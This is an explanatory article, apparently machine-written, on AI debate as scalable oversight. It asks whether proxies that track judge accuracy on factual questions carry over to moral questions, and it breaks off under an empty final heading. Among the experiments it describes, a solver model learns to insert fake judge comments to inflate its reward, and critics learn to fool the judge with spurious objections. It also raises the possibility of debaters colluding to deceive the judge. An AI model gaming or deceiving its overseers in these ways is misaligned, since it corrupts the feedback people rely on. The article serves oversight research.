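# Why Measures That Track Accuracy on Factual Questions Might Not Do So on Value Questions

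## What is a proxy–accuracy relationship, and why carry one over to value questions?

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions the supervisor could not answer alone. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a less capable model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea, and researchers now study it as one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving good feedback to systems that know more or can do more than the people checking them.

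In the original zero-sum game, both debaters see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge names a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A judge who can't tell whether an answer is right may still recognise a flaw once it is pointed out, so a debater with a bad answer has to keep defending it against an opponent who gains by exposing it. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical one that might hold for some judges and questions but not others.

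Experimenters usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. In the 2018 design, however, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested an "open" variant in which one debater picks its answer. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced as a baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is right half the time, while the judge asks questions. This stands in for the common practice of training a model on people's approval of its answers, with no opponent to object.

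One of the factual debates in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. One debater argues that the United States banned such flights and so held back a market that already existed. The other argues that the government paid for exploratory research and dropped it after deciding the idea was not viable. Most lay judges do not know which is right, but the experimenters know that the first debater is. The ground truth is the answer the experimenters have independently of the debate, and judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match it.

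A value question is about what is good, right or preferable, and facts alone do not settle it. One example from the 2018 paper is "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali side replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. In another branch of the debate, the Alaska side objects that Bali is too hot, and the Bali side replies that this judge prefers too hot to too cold. Most of these claims are factual and the judge can check them, but the last is about the judge's own tastes, and the judge cannot look up the right destination.

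Choosing a holiday is a mild example of a value question. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that a debate over "What should we do?" would have to cover ethics, metaethics and strategy. The 2018 paper had already acknowledged that a reader could believe debate works for telling whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, yet doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

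### The measurement problem

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes a difficulty that underlies everything below. People want to use debate for questions that have no other source of truth. If they had one, they could train a model on it directly and would not need debate. But without one, nobody can measure whether debate produces correct answers to the questions where it would be most useful.

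To get around this problem, they started with simple, verifiable domains, where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. A debate then succeeds if the debater arguing for the correct answer wins. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, for example, the debaters had read a short story and the judge had not. Because the experimenters had an answer key, they could calculate that judges picked the right answer to a question about the story in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies.

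The 2019 paper lists what a good test question needs. The experimenters must know the true answer. The false answer must be plausible, or honest debaters will win however poor the judge is. The debaters must know more than the judge, and neither should be able to write out a complete proof within the length limit. The judge needs some facts to check, so a debate about how a coin landed is useless if only the debaters ever see it. Honest debaters should not win through "tells" such as tone of voice, which would not help against an AI. The experiment needs enough questions, judges and debaters for the statistics to work. Optionally, the task targets a known bias. Ideally, the questions resemble those people will want to ask future AI. The paper names science, mathematics and ethics as areas where people will want to ask them.

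Ethics, the last item on that list, is hard to reconcile with the first requirement. Irving and Askell said that perhaps no single experiment can meet every criterion, and suggested starting with synthetic tasks and working up to realistic ones. They also relaxed the first requirement a little. For debates between specialists, they accepted an answer the field agrees on, which they called only approximate truth. In one of their trial debates, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, nobody had proved the answer. So even for technical questions, ground truth can be more or less firmly established. But this relaxed requirement still depends on a consensus, and there is none on a moral dilemma that divides careful people.

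Seven years later, researchers have barely begun to work towards realistic value questions. Carro and colleagues observe that the topics on which people hold strong prior beliefs, such as politically polarised ones, often lack an objective answer, so debate experiments still rely mostly on questions that have one. They count only one exception. Experimenters could instead measure whether a debate shifts judges' opinions on a subjective question, but Carro and colleagues point out that a shift is not necessarily an improvement.

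Irving and Askell (2019) were more hopeful about finding good judges. They thought that people probably differ in how well they judge debates, and that it might be possible to identify the good judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, of experts, or of people who had longer to think. They wanted filters that work without an independent source of truth, but added that researchers would still need ground truth in experiments to find out whether a filter works, and that any filter could introduce its own bias into the choice of judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) later used such a filter in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They cut thirty human judges to twenty-one based on how well the judges agreed with one another and how good their explanations were, and deliberately did not use the answer key in the selection.

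That procedure, checking a measure where the answers are known and then using it where they are not, applies to much more than choosing judges.

### Measures that need no answer key

A proxy is a measure that researchers can compute without ground truth and use as a stand-in for accuracy. Five kinds matter here.

The best studied is the debater's win rate. Khan and colleagues define it, for debater 1 against debater 2 over $N$ questions, as

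$$\omega_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{J(q_i, a_{i1}, a_{i2}) = a_{i1}\},$$

where $J$ is the judge's choice between the two answers to question $q_i$, and debater 1 defends $a_{i1}$. The sum counts the questions on which the judge sided with debater 1. Nothing in it refers to which answer is true. Since some answers are easier to defend than others, the experimenters swap the sides and average the two results. To compare many debaters at once they convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, in which a debater rated $E_1$ beats one rated $E_2$ with probability $1/(1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400})$. A lead of 400 points means winning about ten times in eleven.

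Another proxy is agreement, or how often different judges who read the same debate reach the same verdict. Confidence is the probability or score a judge attaches to a verdict. Carro and colleagues had judges report it on a scale from 0 to 100.

A verdict is stable if it stays the same under changes that should not matter. Khan and colleagues ran each model judgment twice, the second time with the debaters in the opposite order. The 2018 paper suggested a related check within a single debate, which is to ask for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new statement still swings that opinion at the end, the method is not working.

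A judge is logically consistent if their verdicts on connected questions don't contradict each other. Suppose a judge accepts that the United States hurt an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights, and also that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. An observer who knows no aviation history can tell that the judge is wrong about at least one of these. A judge who ranks Bali above Alaska, Alaska above Ohio and Ohio above Bali is also inconsistent.

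All five proxies can look good when the verdicts are bad. Irving and Askell thought of debate as an amplifier that would help judges above some threshold of ability and magnify the biases of judges below it. A debater who has learned to exploit a judge's prejudice will win often. If the judges share that prejudice, they will also agree with one another, and they may well be confident and consistent too. Only a comparison with known answers can show how often this happens. That comparison gives the proxy–accuracy relationship, which is the observed link between a proxy's value and the share of correct verdicts across debaters, protocols or questions.

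Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo ratings in debate, but fell as consultants became better at winning in consultancy. Persuasiveness therefore has no fixed connection with truth. Something about the debate format connected the two on those questions, and anyone who argues for relying on win rates elsewhere has to explain what that was and why it should be present there too.

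### The transfer inference

Researchers already extrapolate from relationships of this kind. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) takes a positive trend between debating skill and judge accuracy as evidence that debate will continue to favour the truth when AI systems are more advanced. This extrapolates from weaker debaters to stronger ones. Evidence for doing so does not automatically justify extrapolating from factual questions to value questions.

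Some of these measures have already been applied to value questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used Elo ratings and Khan's win rate for debates on moral dilemmas and contested matters of opinion, while acknowledging that judge accuracy could not be computed. Models won more often when they defended positions they already held, but a separate model that compared the arguments in pairs rated those made against the debater's own position as better. These results don't contradict each other, because persuasiveness and argument quality are different things. But someone who wants to use one of them as a proxy for good judgment has to choose between them without the correct answers that could guide the choice on factual questions.

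The reasoning that would justify relying on a proxy in such a setting can be written as three premises and a conclusion.

1. On factual questions, the proxy tracks judge accuracy.
2. Whatever produces that link on factual questions is also at work on value questions.
3. Accuracy means something on value questions: there is a criterion that a verdict can meet or miss.
4. Therefore the proxy tracks accuracy on value questions, and researchers can rely on it where they have no answers to check.

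For win rates, the usual candidate for the "whatever" in premise 2 is the asymmetry between truth and falsehood that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed. If extra skill helps the debater with the right answer more than it helps the opponent, the right answer will win more often as two equally skilled debaters improve together. Agreement between judges would need a different explanation, perhaps that careful people converge on the truth and make their mistakes in different directions. Premise 2 could therefore hold for one proxy and fail for another, so it has to be argued separately for each.

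A weaker form of the conclusion may be all an experimenter needs. Irving and Askell thought that a comparative finding (one debate format is reliably better than another) was more likely to generalise than an absolute one (this format finds the truth with 90% confidence). A proxy that only ranked formats correctly on value questions would still help experimenters choose between them. Irving and Askell worried mainly about false positives, in which a method appears to work in an experiment but does not.

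One objection to Premise 1 is that the link is inconsistent even on factual questions. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, which is mostly favourable to debate, Julian Michael notes that the gains seen with hidden stories did not appear when DeepMind researchers tried some other kinds of task.

Value pluralism, where informed and careful people still answer differently because they weigh values differently, mainly challenges premise 3. If two opposed verdicts can both be free of error, it is unclear what a single accuracy figure would measure. In an artificial example from *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), a position on free will fared badly when an AI adjudicator assessed only logic, but won most of its debates with the same general arguments when the adjudicator assessed only ethics. Pluralism also threatens premise 2 as applied to agreement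 between judges, because disagreement would no longer have to come from mistakes. Michael also challenges premise 3, arguing that people's stated preferences are often not what they want on reflection, and that nobody has access to the idealised self whose verdicts could serve as the standard.

Group identity bears on premise 2. Where an answer signals membership of a political or religious group, judges may respond more to which side an argument favours than to how good it is, and the mechanism that rewarded true answers in debates about short stories might stop working. Identity can also matter for factual questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied debates over factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, which have known answers.

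The objection from the structure of value arguments also challenges premise 2. Debate narrows a dispute to a point the judge can check, such as a quotation, a pixel or a passport rule, but an argument about what matters more may not reduce to one.

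## Which label-free measures track accuracy on factual questions?

Machine-learning researchers call a known correct answer a label, so the five proxies are label-free measures. Most of the evidence that any of them tracks accuracy is about win rates. Much of it comes from the experiment by Khan and colleagues, or from later variations on that experiment with other tasks, models and protocols.

### Win rates when the judge cannot see the text

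Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and used science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, only the debaters could read the story. They could quote from it, and a tool marked quotations that matched the text exactly. The experimenters told the judge to trust only those quotations.

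Testing how accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive requires debaters of many different strengths. Two methods produced them without training any new models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N versions of an argument and a second model picks the one that looks most persuasive. Like the judge, the second model had not read the story, so it could only choose what would appeal to an uninformed judge. In critique-and-refinement, another model criticises a draft and the debater rewrites it using the most helpful criticism. Best-of-N made debaters more persuasive than critique-and-refinement, with gains up to about sixteen versions.

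Twenty of these debaters then played a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and the experimenters calculated an Elo rating for each from its win rates. Only then did they use the answer key, to give each debater two further ratings: $E^C$ for when it defends the correct answer and $E^I$ for when it defends the incorrect one. If a debater argues against a copy of itself, the Elo formula gives the chance that the judge picks the correct answer as

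$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(E^C-E^I)/400}}.$$

When $E^C$ and $E^I$ are equal, the judge is right half the time. A gap of 100 points between them raises the judge's accuracy to 64%, and a gap of 200 raises it to 76%. The formula does not include the debater's overall rating. If some trick added 100 points to both $E^C$ and $E^I$, the debater would beat more opponents, but judges would be no more accurate. Overall Elo can therefore track accuracy only if the gap widens as the rating rises.

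In the tournament, debaters had higher Elo ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. The experimenters also measured judges' accuracy by having copies of each model debate each other on a separate set of 400 questions. Accuracy correlated strongly with the tournament ratings. With the most persuasive debaters, model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they answered without help. Two other judge models produced different ratings, but accuracy still rose with rating.

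Extra skill seems to have helped the correct side more partly because debaters could quote the story. When Khan and colleagues let debaters argue but not quote, accuracy fell, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When debaters could only quote, accuracy was much higher than with quotes and arguments together. Stronger debaters also used more verified quotations. A story usually contains more passages that support the true answer than the false one, so getting better at finding passages helps a debater more when its answer is true. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

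### Why consultancy went the other way

When the experimenters optimised consultants in the same way, some of the fall in accuracy was simple arithmetic. Let $p_C$ be how often the judge accepts a consultant who argues for the correct answer, and $p_I$ how often the judge accepts one who argues for the incorrect answer. Each kind of consultant appears half the time, so the win rate and the accuracy are

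$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_C + p_I), \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_C + 1 - p_I).$$

A consultant who always wins makes both $p_C$ and $p_I$ equal to 1, so accuracy is exactly 50%. When the win rate $w$ is above one half, accuracy cannot exceed $1.5 - w$. Debate has no such limit, because each win for one debater is a loss for the other.

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that the AI judge in these consultancies believed the consultant about 90% of the time. By the formula above, a judge that does this can be right at most 60% of the time. The model judges in Khan and colleagues' main comparison were right 54% of the time. So the reversal is partly due to one judge's tendency to believe the consultant.

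Optimisation also made consultants arguing for the wrong answer more persuasive relative to those arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at arguing for true answers and poor at arguing for false ones, which left more room to improve the arguments for false answers. If they are right, the same imbalance should have existed in debate, and the opponent prevented it from lowering accuracy.

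The follow-up that Michael describes, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, replaced the gullible judge with one trained to give calibrated probabilities, so that when it reports 70%, it is right about 70% of the time. The debaters trained by playing against themselves, and the researchers measured their skill by win rate against earlier and later versions. Debate was still the only protocol in which greater skill went with significantly higher accuracy. This supports a milder contrast than the 2024 result. Win rate and accuracy are positively linked in debate, but nobody has shown a positive link in consultancy.

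Debate's advantage over consultancy extends beyond stories. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised human accuracy on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found a similar difference for claims about COVID-19. Both results show that debate helped people, but not whether more persuasive debaters helped them more.

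Whether a win rate tracks accuracy also depends on how experimenters assign the answers. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, some consultants argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves. Judges agreed with these consultants more often than with debaters who had the same freedom, and on the tasks with a hidden text they were also more accurate. Win rate and accuracy may both have been higher on those tasks because the consultant had chosen correctly on 88% of the questions, so a judge who simply agreed would usually be right. On the questions where the consultant had chosen wrongly, judges did much worse in consultancy than in debate.

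### Tasks with nothing hidden

Reading a story that the judge cannot see is an unusual kind of expertise. An advanced AI system might instead reason better than its supervisor about material they can both read. To cover such cases, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested debate on nine tasks. Three had a text hidden from the judge, as in QuALITY, and one combined text with images. The other five were "closed" tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

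The researchers calculated Elo ratings for five debaters. Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer. For judge accuracy to rise with Elo, this advantage must grow with a debater's overall rating, and it did not clearly do so. On the hidden-text tasks the advantage grew slightly, and judge accuracy rose with Elo. On the closed tasks there was no clear trend, and the debaters had similar ratings and similar accuracies. Overall, the researchers found a small positive effect and concluded that the 2024 finding "may not generalise that robustly to tasks other than QuALITY".

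They suggest that judges on the hidden-text tasks depend more on what the debaters tell them. A judge who can read the problem has their own view of it, so a better debater changes the verdict less often. The proxy does not always track accuracy. In one comparison, letting the strongest model pick the best of four arguments raised its Elo rating but did not significantly improve judge accuracy.

The two experiments are also harder to compare because the later one had five debaters instead of twenty, calculated ratings from opening arguments only, had the debater choose among its own drafts, and covered a narrower range of optimisation. A weak trend across five points is poor evidence that no trend exists, but it is better evidence that the strong trend on QuALITY was partly due to the hidden story.

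Two years later, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, worked out in more detail when debate helps a judge who can see everything. In their protocol, one model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. They measured the judge with macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly.

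Debate improved on consultancy by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings with the main prompts, and made no measurable difference in the other two (+1.4 and −0.2 points). Debate helped in the pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The judge's skill at solving the problems did not predict whether debate helped. The benefit came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Almost all of it came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

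Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairings are enough to suggest a hypothesis but not to establish a law. Researchers need an answer key to check their condition that the critic is a better classifier than the judge, but they can use the transcripts to check the other condition, that the judge verifies claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, verification dropped by tens of percentage points once a critic joined in. The judge's rate of verification could therefore be a label-free measure in its own right, though the evidence so far comes only from this small set of models.

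*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the strength of debaters and judges more systematically, and its results were consistent with the earlier finding that judge accuracy may improve with better models. It assumed that the two debaters oppose each other. That assumption would fail if advanced systems cooperated to deceive the judge. Elasky and colleagues report that, in the same work, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger under every protocol, including debate.

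### What happens when models train against the judge

Choosing the best of sixteen arguments tests a proxy only lightly. Training is a harder test, because a model rewarded thousands of times for winning has many chances to find arguments that win without being true. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this test on competition-style mathematics problems. They had the answers but kept them out of debate training, so they could compare the proxy with accuracy.

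In the baseline, a model writes a solution and a weaker model votes eight times on whether it is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes that call the solution correct, so it is a win rate with a judge but no opponent. In the debate version, a critic attacks the solution before the vote. If the solver's reward is $r$, the critic's is $1-r$.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, so someone who could see only the reward would have thought the training was going well. The solver had learned to insert fake comments from the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

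With a critic, the reward rose less and the judge's verdicts stayed roughly as reliable as at the start for much longer. Solver accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to accuracy not falling after its peak, since nobody without an answer key would know when to stop training.

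During debate training, the win rate between two copies of a model may not show whether they are improving. If both improve at the same speed, neither wins more often, so a flat win rate could mean rapid learning or none. Kenton and colleagues had to match each player against opponents from earlier and later in training to see who had improved. Khan's team rated debaters with a tournament instead of debates between copies for the same reason.

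In an early version of the experiment, which had no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote more and more until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words corrected this. Khan and colleagues had found the same bias in 2024, when asking debaters for 200 or 300 words instead of 100 raised their Elo ratings. At first they could not tell whether a new prompt had improved the arguments or only lengthened them. The favourable results therefore rest on win rates measured after the experimenters had found and removed this bias.

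Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They describe parallel work by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) on easier mathematics problems, where solvers became more accurate while critics learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. The direction of the effect on the judge therefore depends on the set-up. Kenton and colleagues also warn that tasks involving value judgments may behave differently, since an AI judge may find it harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk in those tasks than in mathematics.

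### Agreement and confidence among model judges

The simplest way to use agreement is to ask one judge the same question several times and take the majority answer. Khan and colleagues found that taking three votes from GPT-4-Turbo cut its errors in debate by 19%, and that more votes did not reduce them further. In consultancy, extra votes lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point.

A short calculation suggests why. If a judge picks the correct answer to a question with probability $p$ on each independent vote, a majority of three is correct with probability $p^2(3-2p)$. A judge with $p=0.7$ improves to 78%, but one with $p=0.4$ drops to 35%. Voting makes whichever answer the judge favors more likely to win. Debate led the judge to favor the correct answer on more questions, so voting helped. When a consultant persuades the judge to favor a wrong answer, taking more votes from the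 same judge makes that answer more likely to win.

Using several different judges may not solve this. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three to seven AI judges that voted or deliberated after a debate, and no arrangement significantly improved the group's accuracy, even with more judges. When groups of similar models deliberated, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones, even where the judges with the correct answer had been more confident. The pattern reversed in groups of diverse models. Discussion among similar judges can therefore increase agreement while reducing accuracy, so a researcher who wants to use agreement as a proxy for accuracy would do better to record verdicts before the judges talk.

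Confidence has a mixed record too. Human judges' confident verdicts were more reliable in both studies, but the model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were consistently overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reported more than 98% confidence in a verdict and then reversed it when the two answers swapped places. Those verdicts scored high on confidence but low on stability, although both measures are supposed to indicate accuracy.

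### Consistency in forecasting

The most developed test of logical consistency comes from research on forecasting rather than debate. A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, so a measure that works sooner would be useful. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) proposes asking AI forecasters about logically connected events and measuring how inconsistent their answers are.

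Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a candidate will win an election and a 70% chance that someone else will. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, and they add up to 1.2. A trader could sell the forecaster a one-dollar bet on each event at its own prices, collect $1.20, and pay out one dollar whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues use the size of such a guaranteed profit as their measure of inconsistency. In their version prices move as the trader buys, which gives, for an event $x$ and a forecaster $F$,

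$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{F(x)\,(1-F(\neg x))} + \sqrt{(1-F(x))\,F(\neg x)}\right).$$

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give zero, 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, which is the threshold for failing the check, and 0.5 and 0.7 give about 0.04. A second measure, based on statistical testing, is how far the answers are from what a consistent but noisy forecaster would produce.

They applied ten checks of this kind to forecasters built from eight language models, and compared the results with the Brier score, the standard measure of forecasting accuracy. For $n$ events with forecast probabilities $f_i$ and outcomes $o_i$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), it is

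$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2.$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The questions came from prediction markets and news articles, and all had resolved by September 2024, after the models' training data ended. Since lower is better on both measures, a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The table gives the correlations for the guaranteed-profit measure, with errors on a general-knowledge test (MMLU) in the last row for comparison.

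| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of conditional probabilities | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both events happen | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| At least one event happens | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| General-knowledge errors | 0.55 | 0.38 |

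The conditional probability check tracked accuracy best on the market questions. To pass it, a forecaster who gives a bill a 50% chance of passing the lower house, and a 40% chance of passing the upper house if it does, must give it a 20% chance of passing both. The negation check tracked accuracy fairly well on one set of questions, but on the other, forecasters who did better on it tended to be less accurate.

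One reason for the difference may be that a poor forecaster can pass some checks more easily than others. As Paleka and colleagues note, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything is perfectly consistent on negation and rewording. It fails the conditional check, because it gives 50% for two events both happening when its other answers imply 25%. Passing that check takes some understanding of how the two events are related, which a forecaster also needs to be accurate.

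This explanation differs from the one that fits debate, because consistency does not itself make a forecast true. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this common cause accounts for part of the correlation. The last row of the table gives a rough idea of how much. General knowledge alone predicts accuracy fairly well, and several consistency checks do no better. The two conditional checks do better on both sets of questions, so they seem to measure something more specific than general knowledge. All of these figures are uncertain because the number of forecasters is small.

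They also tested the effect of improving the proxy directly, by building a forecaster that asks itself related questions, finds contradictions and adjusts its probabilities to remove them. It became more consistent on the checks they corrected for, but did not become reliably more consistent on the other checks, or more accurate. In Khan and colleagues' debates, raising the proxy had also raised accuracy, because extra persuasive skill helped the correct side more. When a common cause links the proxy to accuracy, as seems to be the case in forecasting, the proxy can help people choose between existing systems, but training a system to score well on it may improve nothing else.

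Consistency does not track accuracy on every set of factual questions. Raj and colleagues' *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023), cited by Paleka and colleagues, compared consistency under rewording with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models repeating human falsehoods, and found little or no correlation. We would expect this if a model had learned a popular misconception and repeated it however the question was worded.

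Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve in 2028. Forecasters receive a consistency score on these checks immediately, before anyone can mark their answers. The argument for relying on that score is that the same checks ranked forecasters fairly well on events in 2024. This is also a transfer inference, but an unusually safe one, because the later questions are of the same kind and accuracy is still measured by the Brier score. When the questions resolve, anyone will be able to calculate the Brier scores and see whether the more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

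## What could accuracy mean for a value question?

The answers to the forecasting questions in Paleka and colleagues' checks will be known in 2028, but no such date will settle whether a city should ban cars from its centre. A debate about a ban can bring out facts, such as how far air pollution would fall, which shops would lose customers and how disabled residents would get to the doctor. Suppose two judges, Maya and Tom, read the same debate and agree on all of these facts. Maya votes for the ban because she cares most about children's health, and Tom votes against it because he cares most about people being free to travel as they choose. To report judge accuracy, an experimenter has to decide how many of these verdicts were correct.

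To count correct verdicts, the experimenter needs a correct answer $c(q)$ for each question $q$. On a value question, $c(q)$ might be a moral truth that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, the conclusion this judge would reach after full information and long reflection, or the decision a group would reach by a fair procedure. A value question might also have no correct answer.

### A truth independent of attitudes

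The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realists as people who hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true. Many realists add that the facts do not depend on what anybody thinks. In *Moral realism*, Dancy (2011) compares this to safety: people can't make an action right by agreeing that it is, any more than they can make a bomb safe that way. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, defends a strong version of realism, on which moral truths are perfectly objective and cannot be reduced to facts about nature.

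Realists can still think that people's feelings affect what is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out that the rightness of an action usually depends partly on things like the pain it causes. Whether the city should ban cars may therefore depend on how much its residents suffer from fumes, or would suffer from losing their cars. For a realist, the answer does not depend on whether Maya, Tom or the voters approve.

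If there is a truth of this kind about the ban, either Maya or Tom is wrong. The correct verdict is the same for every judge, although some may be better at finding it. There is also a fact about whether the proxy transfers, but nobody can check it by looking up $c$. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell set this sense of "good" aside because, whatever philosophers decide about it, it is not yet available as a target for training.

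The best-known objection to realism starts from disagreement. The philosopher John Mackie argued that moral codes vary because ways of life vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) discusses his example that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He found this explanation more plausible than the idea that most societies perceive objective values very badly. By the same reasoning, Tom may value the freedom to drive because he has always driven.

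Enoch replies that disagreement does not show that there is no truth. The ancient Greeks thought slavery was permissible and people today think it is not, but this shows only that no truth about slavery has been accepted by everyone. The Greeks may have been wrong. He also thinks realists can explain why moral disagreement is so common. Moral questions are complicated, people reason carelessly, and they often have more to lose than mathematicians usually do when judging a theorem. For example, Peter Singer argues that people should give almost all their money to famine relief, and anyone who accepts this must either give up most of what they own or think of themselves as a terrible person.

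This explanation is less convincing for disagreements that would persist even if everyone were fully informed and reasoned well. Enoch doubts that agreement on all the facts would end moral disagreement. But Davis argues in *An Alternative to Relativism* (2010) that even people with no cognitive shortcomings could disagree when there is a single, non-relative moral truth. If he is right, persistent disagreement cannot refute realism. However, careful thinkers could then reason well and still miss the truth, and Enoch admits that moral facts radically beyond anyone's reach would be little comfort to a realist.

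If moral realism is true, there is a fact about whether a proxy for accuracy on factual questions also works on value questions, but further argument is needed to show that it does. A judge in a debate about a short story can check a quotation, but a judge in a moral dispute may have to rely on their own moral sense. Some philosophers argue that evolution shaped this sense to help people cooperate, not to detect moral truths. A debater could then become better at appealing to it without becoming more likely to win with the true answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Enoch's response that cooperation may itself be morally valuable, in which case evolution would have pushed people roughly towards the truth.

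### What the judge would conclude on reflection

Irving and Askell prefer a criterion based on the judge. Under it, the correct answer is whatever Tom would say if someone had pointed out his biases to him, given him all the knowledge in the world and let him think for as long as he liked. They call this "reflective equilibrium", a term from the philosopher John Rawls.

Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for a method of moral reasoning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person begins with considered judgments, those they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain. They look for general principles that would explain these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other until everything fits. In the "wide" version, they also consider every plausible principle and the arguments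 for it, though Rawls doubted that anyone could finish.

Tom might start with the principle that a city should never stop people travelling as they choose. But he also thinks the city was right to ban lorries from the street outside a school. He could decide that he was wrong about the lorries, or limit the principle to travel that doesn't harm bystanders. If he limits the principle, and the debate has convinced him that exhaust fumes harm children in the centre, he may come to favour the car ban. His vote against it would then have been a mistake by his own standards. Or he might reflect for years and conclude that the harm is too small to justify the loss of freedom.

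Irving and Askell expect some disagreements between individuals and between cultures to persist even at reflective equilibrium. The correct answer $c(q)$ therefore becomes $c_j(q)$, which may differ for each judge $j$. Whether a proxy transfers still has an answer, but that answer may differ between Maya and Tom. A win rate might track accuracy for judges who weigh arguments patiently but not for judges who respond to whatever frightens them.

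The main objection is that a person's reflection may have no single endpoint. Rawls accepted that the order in which someone considers things could affect where they finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) in which the order and wording of moral problems influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. If Tom would support the ban after hearing about health first but oppose it after hearing about freedom first, $c_{\text{Tom}}$ is undefined for this question. Irving and Askell are themselves unsure whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. A separate objection, from realists, is that someone can think carefully, reach a coherent set of beliefs and still be wrong.

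A more modest criterion is fidelity, the share of verdicts that match what the judge's present values support, given correct facts. An experimenter who measures fidelity doesn't have to predict how endless reflection would change Tom. But if Tom opposes the ban partly because he dislikes cyclists, that dislike counts as one of his values, while reflection might have removed it.

### When neither person is mistaken

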